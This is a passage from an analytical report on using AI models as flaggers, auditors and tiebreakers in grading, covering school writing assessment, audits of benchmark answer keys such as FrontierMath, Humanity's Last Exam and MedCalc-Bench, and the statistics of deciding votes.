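Teachers judge some of the pairs too, usually about 10%. A teacher counts as agreeing with the AI if they picked the piece with the higher final score, and the larger the gap between the two scores, the more serious a disagreement is. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* (2025) reported agreement of 80% to 85% across four large assessments. The company reviewed all the big disagreements, asked the schools to review them too, and concluded that every one was a human error.

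No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces from 177 secondary schools, on which teachers made 133,983 choices. The teacher and the scale disagreed in 22,913 cases. Half of those gaps were 15 points or less, which is close to a tie, and only 324 were above 80 points, or two standard deviations. Flagging every gap above 45 points, rather than 80, would give reviewers about 2,300 cases. That would probably catch more errors, but also more pairs on which good teachers could reasonably differ. The company again attributed all the very large disagreements to human error, but acknowledged some AI errors among the smaller ones.

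The comparison makes human errors easier to see than AI errors. Each flag marks a disagreement between one teacher's choice and scores that combine about 20 judgments per piece. A teacher who picks the wrong piece can produce an 80-point disagreement, while an equally bad choice by the model has little effect on the scores because it is combined with the other judgments. The largest gaps would therefore tend to be human errors even if teachers and the model made bad choices equally often. A fair search for serious AI errors would also compare the model's individual choices with a scale built only from teachers' judgments.

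Handwriting also complicates the results, because teachers read the original page while the model judges an AI's typed transcription of it. The transcription may protect pupils from human bias against untidy handwriting. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias?* describes experienced examiners guessing from scruffy writing that a pupil was a boy who "can't be bothered writing too much". In the largest disagreement from the 70,000-piece assessment, one piece was hard to read, and the company said an accurate transcription showed it was good.

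But transcription is also most likely to go wrong on messy pages. No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions*, updated in February 2026, describes unreadable writing by young children that the AI turned into complex sentences, which then won comparisons. The company's *Solving marking at scale!*, from the same month, said it still hadn't found a major disagreement caused by the AI's judging, and blamed such cases on transcription. Knowing which step failed is useful for engineers, but the pupil gets the wrong score either way. A reviewer who relies on the typed version could also mistake a correct human choice for an error.

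By March 2026, No More Marking had given up the stronger claim. Its *What to do if you spot an AI error* says that about 0.5% to 1% of comparisons produce larger disagreements that need explaining. It attributes most of these to human error and a small number to AI error, typically on unusual responses, such as a few words where the task called for an essay.

The same page tells schools to look at scripts marked in red, on which judges disagreed unusually often, and says that all AI errors should show up this way. Checking the red scripts can't confirm this claim of perfect recall. If every AI judgment of a piece relies on the same bad transcription, those judgments will tend to agree, and with 90% AI judging, only two human judgments could reveal the problem. A teacher who commented on the company's February post said their school had noticed the transcription errors and was considering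 a limit of 50% AI judging for young writers, partly because more human judgments would expose more of these errors.

The most independent check so far compares scores with results from an earlier test that only people had judged. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that about 23,000 pupils took both that test and a later one, and that human and AI scores on the later test both correlated highly with the earlier results. This is good evidence that the AI's scores measure roughly what teachers' scores measure. It doesn't test whether the flags are correct, because the correlation across 23,000 pupils could be high even if hundreds of individual scores were badly wrong.

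Nobody outside the company and its participating schools seems to have checked the large disagreements. The company's reports list them as disagreements between a human and the AI, so reviewers can tell which verdict is the AI's, and this may sway them. A stronger test would give the original handwritten pages to new judges who don't know which piece the teacher or the AI preferred.

### Flags on AI-written work

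AI evaluators, like exam boards, use flags because people miss things when they read long answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which studies false statements in medical answers, added GPT-5 as a judge alongside human annotators. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 sections. The annotators had disagreed on 402 of these, and in another 389 only GPT-5 had flagged an error. Adjudicators found errors in most of the sections, but that result combines GPT-5's flags with the annotators' disagreements.

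A model judge can help find experts' grading errors without being more accurate than the experts. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people with experience of olympiad mathematics grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time. Most of the disagreements arose because a grader overlooked an error in the proof.

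Suppose a human grader and a model judge are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 grades, the model would disagree with the human on about 95, and the human would be wrong in roughly half of those. A reviewer would need to read about two of these flagged proofs to find one wrong grade, compared with about 20 proofs picked at random. The assumed accuracy is realistic, since GPT-5 agreed with the human grades 90.8% of the time, but real errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

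Precision can be worse when the judge and the expert read the rubric differently. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often identified the mistake but graded it more harshly. It also marked down some students for using a different method from the instructor's. On one late part of a problem, the two groups of assistants agreed on solution quality 93% of the time, but each agreed with the model only 33% of the time. Most flags on that part would have led a reviewer to recheck the rubric.

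*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports similar disputes. GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the paper's judges, blindly re-graded 25 proofs that the judges had passed and a human had failed. It agreed with the human on 15. Some of the disputes were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The sample is small and GPT-5.5 isn't a reference standard, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 72% precision from the clinical exam will carry over to other work.

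The apparent precision also depends on how reviewers check the flags. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer checked the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Some of that difference must come from the critic selecting which answers to flag and pointing to real faults that a second reader would have missed, but some may come from reviewers accepting persuasive but mistaken critiques. The comparison can't separate these effects.

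*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gave the models even more influence. Two people re-checked disputed hallucination labels, which mark unsupported statements in AI-written text. Both could see the original label and two language models' reasons for their verdicts. If the two people couldn't agree after discussion, the label was decided by a majority of five votes: theirs, the original label and the two models' verdicts. Measuring either model's accuracy against the resulting labels therefore partly measures its agreement with itself.

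## Can a model judge find wrong answer keys?

In many tests of AI systems, an expert writes each question and records the correct answer, and software or a model judge then checks each system's answer against that key. A wrong key affects every system that takes the test, whereas an examiner who misses a question in one interview affects only one student. The examiner can also usually defend a flagged score, but the expert who wrote the key is rarely available to explain it. An auditor may have only the recorded answer and a short written solution, which can contain the same mistake.

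Wrong answer keys lower a model's measured score more as the model improves. Suppose a share *e* of the keys is wrong and a model correctly answers a share *a* of the questions. If the model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the key, its measured score is about (1 − *e*)*a*. With a fifth of the keys wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time loses 18 points, while one that is right 10% of the time loses only 2, which hardly anyone would notice.

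### Why hard benchmarks have so many wrong keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) collected 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from subject experts in dozens of fields. Its organizers accepted questions only if leading models of the time failed them. This kept out easy questions but let in those with wrong keys, because a model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 70% of the other 950. Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly removes 665 sound questions and keeps 285. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 15%. Careful reviewers could still catch them, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes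 on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had more thorough reviewers, but they still missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, so checking an answer key can mean solving the problem again. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated that 7% of problems had errors at release, and used 10% as a cautious figure. The 2026 audit led to changes in 42% of the problems.

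In MedCalc-Bench, by contrast, many of the wrong keys came from software. The benchmark tests models on calculating 55 kinds of medical score from patients' notes. To produce the answer keys, its creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and used scripts to do the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value. One script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

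### What the audits found

Auditors have used models to check the answer keys of all three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has had two such audits. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked the whole exam.

| Audit | What the models did | What they flagged | What people concluded | What changed |
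|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, by Epoch AI | Assisted a review of the problems | About a third of problems | Errors in 42% | 135 problems corrected, 12 removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology, by FutureHouse | Compared the keys with published research | 53% of questions | About 29% contradicted by the literature | A smaller, vetted set of questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects, by Zhai and colleagues | Attempted each question repeatedly and proposed repairs | No separate figure | 668 sound, 689 undecided | 1,143 questions revised |
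| MedCalc-Bench test set, by Ye and colleagues | Checked each key, then recalculated it without seeing it | About 27% of 1,047 keys | On 50 disputed items, physicians agreed with 37 new keys and 10 old ones | Physicians' answers where available, mostly the model's elsewhere |

For FrontierMath, human review supported the model's general warning. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the team believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 147 of the original 350 problems as corrected or removed.

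Epoch AI's announcements don't include how many flags the reviewers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate the flags' precision. They also leave out which model Epoch AI used and what it gave the model as input. A third of 350 is about 117, so if the May flags came from a complete pass, that pass missed at least a fifth of the problems that Epoch AI later changed, which limits its recall to roughly 80% at most. But the review was still under way, and later passes may have caught more.

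A model usually has to solve a problem to dispute its key, which helps explain why models could do this in 2026 and not before. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, as recently as early 2026. By June, Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected version.

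The wrong keys had also distorted forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs and found that models had together solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It guessed that this share would stay below 70% even with unlimited further runs. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach. But version 2 corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, which leaves 57% without a known error. The two percentages match partly by luck, since models may have solved some flawed problems and failed some sound ones. Still, errors probably explain much of the apparent ceiling.

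The errors did less harm to comparisons between models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on version 2, but the rankings stayed similar, as expected if a wrong key usually makes every strong model lose the same point.

### Why one audit found 29% and another 18%

FutureHouse's agent raised many more false alarms. It flagged 53% of the chemistry and biology questions, but after experts reviewed a sample, FutureHouse estimated that only 29% of all the questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. Even if the agent had flagged every wrong key, only 55% of its flags would have been right. Deleting every flagged question would therefore have removed many sound ones.

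The exam's organizers later ran their own expert check on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported 18%. The counting rule seems to explain much of the gap, since the organizers' figure rose to 25% when they let a single dissenting expert count against a question.

Requiring two objections to reject a question makes a big difference even when experts rarely make mistakes. Suppose three experts review each question, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, independently. They will reject about 14% of the sound questions if one objection is enough, but fewer than 1% if it takes two. But requiring two objections will also miss more of the errors that only one expert knows enough to notice.

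So 29% and 18% are better read as rates of expert disagreement with the key than as rates of proven error. Some of the remaining difference may come from FutureHouse's focus on conflicts with published papers, since a paper can contradict a correct key if the paper is wrong or describes different conditions. Even 18% is high enough to matter when comparing leading models that score within a few points of each other.

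*HLE-Verified* provides a third, indirect estimate. The 1,143 revised questions are 46% of the exam, but many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues also report results for the text-only questions whose wording or answer they changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on those questions and by 10 points on all text-only questions, which implies that the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only questions. Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share.

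### How much of MedCalc-Bench was wrong

Ye and colleagues ran two checks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, they gave the model the patient's note, the question, the existing key and the steps used to reach it, and let it search the web for the scoring rule. The model checked each key five times, and they counted a key as a likely error only if the model rejected it in at least four runs. This flagged 279 of the 1,047 test items.

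In the second check, the model received only the note and the question and calculated the score itself, again five times. The runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. For 220 of these, the old and new keys differed by more than 5%. For another 66, the model concluded that nobody could calculate the score from the note. One such question applied a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

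The two checks gave similar totals, 26.6% and 27.3%, but they used the same model, so a misunderstanding of a scoring rule could have affected both. The physicians provide better evidence because they calculated answers for 50 items without seeing either key. The original keys' 20% success rate on these items is weak evidence about the rest of the test, since the researchers chose them from the items with the largest disagreements. Ye and colleagues estimated that about 20% of all the original keys were wrong, assuming that every unflagged key was correct.

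No physician checked a sample of the unflagged keys, so the audit can't establish recall. GPT-4 and Gemini may have made some of the same mistakes. An earlier clinician review of the benchmark recommended removing only 10.3% of the test items, which suggests that the total also depends on how strictly the auditor reads the questions.

Correcting an answer key doesn't correct the results already published with it. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench scores that Anthropic reported in January 2026, they came much closer with the original version of the benchmark than with a later revision. They concluded that Anthropic had probably used the old keys.

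### How keys can drift toward the models' answers

When the model disputes a key, a reviewer may keep the key or adopt the model's answer, and only occasionally finds a third answer. Most changes therefore bring the key closer to the model's answers. If reviewers make mistakes, the remaining errors will tend to favor the model that did the auditing.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong keys. A model answers 85% of the questions correctly, whether or not the key is right, and its answer never matches a wrong key. It will dispute all 100 wrong keys and 135 correct ones. If reviewers fix the 100 wrong keys but accept the model's mistaken answer on a tenth of the 135, the new key will have about 14 errors instead of 100. But the model will score 86.4% against the new key, slightly above its true 85%, and a perfect model will score only 98.6%.

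A bias of a point or two hardly matters while models are failing half the questions, but when scores are near the maximum it can hide a real improvement, because a better model loses points on questions it gets right and the auditor got wrong. Repeated audits with similar models could make this worse, since each would confirm the mistakes that the last one introduced.

Higher scores after an audit are therefore weak evidence that the corrections were right. Zhai and colleagues treat rising accuracy on the revised questions as a sign that flawed items had lowered the models' scores. They also report that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after the revisions. Both changes would also appear if the revisers had replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the models gave confidently.

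The scores are consistent with this worry, but they may also have innocent explanations. After revision, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions, and its overall score implies about 40% on the rest. For Grok 4.1 the figures are 43% and about 24%. The exam's admission rule let in easy questions if their keys were wrong, and these would become easy points once someone fixed the keys. The unchanged questions also include many that the reviewers couldn't settle, and wrong keys among those would lower the scores on that group.

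A revision in computer science shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from drift. The question asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check of speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The check used the same model in both roles. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics processors do the two calculations slightly differently and rounding can change the result. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the formula. The formula is right, but an engineer running that check on real hardware could well see a rate just below 1. The original author seems to have had this in mind, and the revised key now accepts the textbook answer that the question was written to catch.

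*HLE-Verified* had safeguards against answer keys drifting toward models' answers. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently, other experts made the final choice, and agreement among models did not count as proof. But models also proposed repairs, with earlier models' answers in their prompt, and the experts making the final choice could consider those proposals. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, which were among those they tested. The revisions don't seem to have favored Qwen in particular, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set while the other models gained 7.8 to 11.5. The keys could still have drifted toward answers that all the leading models share.

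For the flagged items in MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues used a physician's answer wherever they had one. Elsewhere they generally kept Gemini's answer, though they revised some when a physician's answer exposed a recurring mistake. Well over 200 of the new keys therefore came from Gemini. Physicians disagreed with Gemini on 13 of the 50 items they reviewed. If Gemini's error rate were the same on the keys it supplied, about 60 of them would be wrong.

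Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the old keys and the other for matching the new ones. The copy trained on the new keys scored 71.4% on the test, and the copy trained on the old keys scored 62.6%. But the test also used Gemini's new keys, which gave the first of these an advantage whether or not those keys were medically correct. The experiment is good evidence that changing the keys can alter what a model learns, but it can't show which keys are better.

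### What blind review can fix

A blind reviewer answers the question without seeing the old key or the model's answer, so neither can influence the reviewer's answer. The MedCalc-Bench audit hints at how much this matters. Before the blind review, one physician read seven flagged items with the model's critiques and agreed with all seven. The blind physicians rejected about a quarter of the model's answers. The two groups of items were too different for a fair comparison, and it is easier to agree that an old key is wrong than to agree on a new one. But having the expert read the model's argument first would have given much less warning that the new keys also needed correcting.

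Blind review has its own weaknesses. Only one physician reviewed each of the 50 items, so any mistake by that physician went into the reference standard. All three physicians also co-wrote the paper, although they couldn't tell which answers would support its argument. For FrontierMath, a blind reviewer might need days to solve a single problem from scratch.

In mathematics, experts can often do without blind review, because a good flag points to something they can check directly. One key in Humanity's Last Exam gave a general formula for the size of a space, and working out small cases showed that the formula was wrong. Blind review is more valuable for questions like the one about speculative decoding, where a persuasive explanation can change how the expert reads the question.

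As with the clinical exam, reviewers need a sample of undisputed items, ideally mixed in with the disputed ones. For MedCalc-Bench, physicians could have checked a random sample of 100 of the 761 unflagged items. If they had found no errors, the evaluator could have been fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged keys (about 23) were wrong.

Some questions have no single correct answer. One MedCalc-Bench calculation converts a patient's opioid dose into the equivalent dose of morphine. For someone taking 100 milligrams of methadone a day, the older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives 1,200 milligrams of morphine, while the current guidance gives 470. Some state guidelines still follow the older rule. A model that looks up the current guidance will flag the older answer, and a blinded physician may do the same, but neither has found a mistake.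 The evaluator has to name the guideline in the question, accept both answers or leave the question out of the score.

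## How good are final grades when the model casts the deciding vote?

Unlike a flag, which leaves the final grade to a person, a tiebreaking vote decides it. How much the vote helps depends on how often the model is right about items the experts disagree on, and so far only small studies have tested this directly.

### What a deciding vote is worth

Suppose two experts grade items pass or fail, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They split on the other 32%. If the tiebreaker is right on a share *q* of the split items, the share of correct final grades is

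0.64 + 0.32*q*.

A tiebreaker that is right on 80% of the splits brings final accuracy to 90%, and one that is right on 60% brings it to 83%. At 50%, final accuracy is 80%, no better than one expert's, even though the evaluator has paid for two experts and a model. Even a perfect tiebreaker can't raise it above 96%, because the 4% of items that both experts got wrong never reach the tiebreaker. For experts of any accuracy *p* and a tiebreaker that is right on a fraction *q* of the splits, final accuracy is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*, which equals *p* when the tiebreaker is a coin toss.

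The tiebreaker must be more accurate when one expert is better than the other. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, they are both right on 63% of items and split on 34%. The tiebreaker must be right on more than 79% of the splits for the panel to beat the stronger expert alone. A panel of models can also do worse than its best member. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, a majority vote of three cheap model judges matched human pass-or-fail grades on 86.3% of 1,000 proofs, while the best of the three alone matched 87.3%.

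Experts with similar training also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is still right on 80% of items, but both are wrong on 10% instead of 4%. Then both are right on 70%, and they disagree on only 20%.

| Tiebreaker's accuracy on split items | Final accuracy, independent experts | Final accuracy, correlated experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 86% |
| 60% | 83% | 82% |
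| 50% | 80% | 80% |

When experts tend to make the same errors, they split less often, so the model decides fewer cases and more of the experts' errors never reach it. A low split rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the experts are good or are wrong together.

Errors are often correlated because some items are harder than others, and this lowers *q* too. Suppose every grader gets the easy half of the items right and has a 60% chance of being right on each item in the hard half. Each expert is still right 80% of the time, but they now split on 24% of items, all in the hard half. A model exactly as good as the experts is right on 80% of all items but only 60% of the splits, so final accuracy is 82%. An evaluator who put the model's overall accuracy into the formula would have expected 87%. A third human expert of the same ability would do no better than the model.

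Asking the model to explain its vote may not raise *q*. Subasic and colleagues, whose yes-or-no judge did worse on dialogue ratings that divided people, also tested a version that gave explanations. On the most disputed items, this version matched the most common human rating 72% of the time, compared with 75.5% without explanations. An explanation may still help a person who checks the vote, but nobody does so when the model is purely a tiebreaker.

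### Grades with more than two steps

On a scale with several steps, two experts can disagree and both be wrong, and the model can return a grade that neither of them gave. A common rule is to take the middle of the three grades. If one referee recommends minor revisions, another recommends rejection, and the model returns major revisions, the final grade is major revisions. If the model's grade falls outside the experts' range, the nearer expert's grade becomes final. The result therefore always stays within the experts' range, and when their grades are one step apart, the model can only choose between them.

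Averaging gives the model less power over any single item. If the experts score a proof 2 and 5 out of 7 and the model gives it 6, the middle score is 5 and the average is about 4.3. Without the model the average would have been 3.5. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, which compared three models with human reviewers of research abstracts, recommends averaging on the basis of the Spearman-Brown formula. If two ratings of the same items correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is

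*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.5, two ratings have a reliability of 0.67 and three have 0.75. But the formula assumes that the model is as reliable as the people and that its errors are independent of theirs. In the abstract study, the models' reliability dropped markedly on subjective criteria, which is where people most need another opinion. The formula also measures only consistency, so it doesn't account for a constant bias. If the model is always a point too harsh, averaging three ratings makes every grade a third of a point too low, which matters for a pass mark but not for a ranking.

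A judge may also use only some of the available labels. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) had annotators sort changes in a model's answers under five labels. One of the annotators was a language model, which used only three of the labels in fifty judgments and never chose "degraded" or "already correct". One human annotator used four labels and the other used all five. Had the model been the tiebreaker in those fifty judgments, it would never have sided with an annotator who thought an answer had got worse. The researchers replaced it with a person.

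Some evaluators keep part of the disagreement in the score. *SITAR* (2026), which measures how badly speech-recognition errors distort meaning, puts each distortion in one of three tiers. If the tier assigned on review is one step away from the majority of three earlier annotations, the score moves a third of a step toward the majority. The method drops cases with larger gaps. Partial adjustments suit a numerical measure, but they don't help an evaluator who has to pass or fail a piece of work.

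### GPT-5 as third reviewer in three orthopedic reviews

The closest real test of a tiebreaker comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather every study that meets written criteria. Usually two people read each candidate paper and a senior colleague settles their disagreements. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the same papers and criteria as two human reviewers. The 251 papers came from three reviews, on shoulder surgery in young patients, elbow fractures in children and infections after ankle replacement. A senior author ruled on every paper where the two reviewers disagreed with each other or GPT-5 disagreed with them.

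| | Papers | GPT-5 matched the senior author |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers split | 7 | 7 |
| The reviewers agreed and GPT-5 differed | 7 | 4 |
| All three agreed | 237 | Nobody checked |

GPT-5 matched the senior author on all seven splits, voting to include five papers and exclude two. A coin would do this about once in 128 attempts, so the result is good evidence that GPT-5 was better than chance on these papers. But seven splits are too few to estimate precisely how much better. The 95% confidence interval for *q* runs from 59% to 100%, and a tiebreaker that is right 80% of the time would get all seven right about one time in five. With the 80%-accurate experts from the example above, final accuracy would range from 83% to 96% across that interval.

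The seven cases may also not be independent, because five came from the shoulder review, where the same criterion could have caused several of the splits. A reviewer who always voted to include would have matched five of the seven. The orthopedic study used one person's rulings as the standard, whereas *Beyond Majority Vote* sent some of its disputed medical answers to a second adjudicator because medical experts sometimes disagree. Vivekanantha and colleagues also don't describe hiding GPT-5's decisions from the senior author, and seeing them could have influenced the rulings.

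The second row of the table shows four papers on which GPT-5 was right and both reviewers were wrong. For example, the reviewers had included one study that gave no separate results for patients whose bones were still growing, and another whose "children" included 19-year-olds. GPT-5 would have corrected none of these errors as a tiebreaker, because the two reviewers agreed and would have outvoted it. The senior author found the errors by also reading the papers on which GPT-5 disagreed with both reviewers. This use of GPT-5 is flagging, and it doubled the senior author's reading from 7 papers to 14.

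GPT-5 was wrong on the other three. It excluded two eligible papers, apparently because software failed to extract a relevant passage from one PDF and the other paper described its follow-up times unclearly. It wrongly included a paper on children with a second elbow fracture, because the instructions didn't say to exclude them. A senior reviewer with the original PDF and some knowledge of the review's purpose would be less likely to make these mistakes. Missing one paper can matter, since two of the reviews had only 15 eligible studies each.

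The reviewers split on fewer than 3% of the papers, so even a perfect tiebreaker could have changed very few decisions. Settling the splits with GPT-5's votes instead of coin tosses corrected about three or four decisions out of 251. Some decisions on the 237 papers where everyone agreed could also be wrong, and Vivekanantha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them unchecked may have inflated GPT-5's measured accuracy.

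The task also suited a model, because whether a study reports infections five years after surgery is usually a factual question that the paper itself answers. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* tested models on a less factual part of the same work, judging how far flaws in a study could have distorted its results. The models were less accurate than human reviewers and also stricter, often comparing real studies with an ideal design that nobody could have carried out. They may still help point out where a reviewer has been too lenient, but as tiebreakers they would tend to side with the harsher reviewer.

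### Forty disputed proofs

Graders can disagree because they apply different standards, as in a 2026 test on olympiad proofs. For *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Benjamin Grayzel had three cheap model judges grade 1,000 proofs that people had already graded. A proof passed only if all three models passed it, and the result differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then re-graded 40 of these blind.

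GPT-5.5 sided with the human on 22 of the 40 disputed proofs and with the judges on 18. The 40 include the 25 proofs mentioned earlier, which the judges had passed and the human had failed. On the other 15, which the judges had failed and the human had passed, GPT-5.5 sided with the human only 7 times. The sample has too many proofs that the judges passed and the human failed. If it were weighted to match all 121 disputes, GPT-5.5 would have sided with the human about 52% of the time.

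Grayzel didn't treat these votes as showing who was right. GPT-5.5 typically reconstructed the argument, accepted its outline, and then based its grade on one technical question, such as whether the proof may cite a classical theorem. Human graders make the same kind of decision, and being better at mathematics gives a model no special authority over what an olympiad should accept. Grayzel concluded only that the disputes didn't mostly come from obvious mistakes by the cheap judges.

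The grading scale caused some of the disputes. The human graders could give any whole number from 0 to 7, and 6 was a pass. The model judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give either 1 or 6 to a proof they judged mostly right but with a real gap. Of the 45 proofs that the judges passed and a human failed, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. GPT-5.5 could give only the same four scores. When its vote would have confirmed the human's fail on a proof in this group, it gave a 0 or a 1, on average 2.9 points away from the human's score.

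GPT-5.5 also worked without the marking scheme that comes with each problem, which Grayzel hadn't given to any of the judges. The scheme might have settled some of the disputes about partial credit. No senior expert ruled on the 40 proofs, so the test shows how GPT-5.5 would have voted but gives no estimate of *q*. A poor tiebreaker could produce a near-even division, but so could an excellent one if each side was right in about half the disputes.

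### Choosing between two human evaluations

A tiebreaker can also decide between whole studies. ReproNLP is a project that tests whether published human evaluations of language systems can be repeated. Sometimes two teams reran the same evaluation and got contradictory results, with only one team's scores closely matching the original study's. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) took three such cases and had twelve groups of model judges, drawn from eight open models, repeat the evaluations with nearly the same instructions as the people.

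Every model group's scores broadly agreed with the original study and the reproduction that matched it. In the clearest case, people had rated how informative meeting summaries were. The model groups' average scores correlated with the original ratings at 0.89 to 0.97, with one reproduction at 0.94 to 0.98, and with the other at −0.15 to 0.06. Huidrom and Belz suggest that a coding error may have separated the scores from their summaries. They recommend using models this way only when several different models agree strongly with each other and with one of the human evaluations, and disagree strongly with the other.

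That is a sensible way to catch a broken experiment, but it is weak evidence about how models handle close disputes. In all three cases, two of the three human evaluations already agreed, so a majority vote among them would have picked the same side. The correlations are also high largely because of one easy comparison. The meeting data included reference summaries written by people, which the original evaluators and every model group rated far above the rest. Without those summaries, the models' correlation with the original study falls to between about 0.2 and 0.6, judging by the published averages. The outlying reproduction had rated two of the automatic systems above the human-written summaries, which alone was a good reason to suspect it.

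The other cases are less clear. One compared only three systems, too few for a correlation to mean much. Another covered three qualities of basketball reports, and the models' verdict was weaker for grammar than for coherence or repetition. Nobody has confirmed which of the contradictory reproductions went wrong, so these cases can't provide a value for *q* either.

### Choosing, combining and inventing answers

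When two experts disagree on a pass-or-fail grade, one of them must be right. With more than two possible grades, both can be wrong, so the evaluator has to decide whether the model may choose a grade that neither expert gave.

The strictest design makes the model choose one of the annotators' labels. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), the final judge sees three annotators' labels and reasoning. If all three labels differ, it must pick the one with the best reasoning. This prevents the judge from introducing a new wrong label, but also from correcting the result when all three annotators are wrong.

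In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*, Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) gave the model more freedom. Three language models annotated the opinions in product and restaurant reviews, recording what each opinion was about, the words that expressed it and whether it was positive. A harder version of the task also required a category. An adjudicating model then read the review and all three sets of annotations and wrote a final set. On the easier version, 94% of its annotations were exact copies of one of the proposals. On the harder version, with the largest models, 53% were copies, 14% combined parts of different proposals, and the other 33% contained something that none of the three annotating models had proposed.

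For example, one reviewer called a laptop "great" for playing video on a television. One annotator categorized this opinion as being about the laptop in general, another as the performance of a different device, and the third as the processor in general. The adjudicator chose the performance of the laptop, which matched the human answer key. None of the annotators had given that answer, so a vote among their three complete answers couldn't have produced it.

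This freedom helped most on the harder version. With the largest models, the adjudicator had an F1 score of 40.5 out of 100 on restaurant reviews, compared with 28.4 for the best annotator and 27.3 for the best voting rule. On the easier version, the adjudicator and a strict voting rule each scored higher on two of the four datasets. Rereading the text probably helps more when the annotators have often missed the right answer. But 40.5 is still low, and many of the adjudicator's answers were wrong.

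When two experts disagree and one of them is right, a model that must choose between their answers can at worst pick the wrong one. If the evaluator lets the model invent its own answer, the model can replace both with a third that no expert has supported, which strengthens the case for human review.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) includes that review. It sorts 257 papers by the evaluation problems each one discusses, using 22 tags. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 separately tagged every paper and gave exactly the same tags to 217. For the other 40, GPT-6 Astra acted as the third judge, as in CLEV, and read the paper and both sets of tags. It could keep either set or write a new one, including tags that both annotators had missed, and had to support its choice with evidence from the paper.

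The researchers then checked all 257 papers against the source texts, including the 217 on which the first two models had agreed, and looked for missing tags as well as wrong ones. The deciding vote therefore produced only draft tags. Checking every paper took much more human work than reviewing only the 40 disputes, but it could catch errors that the first two models shared.

### A tiebreaker that has already voted

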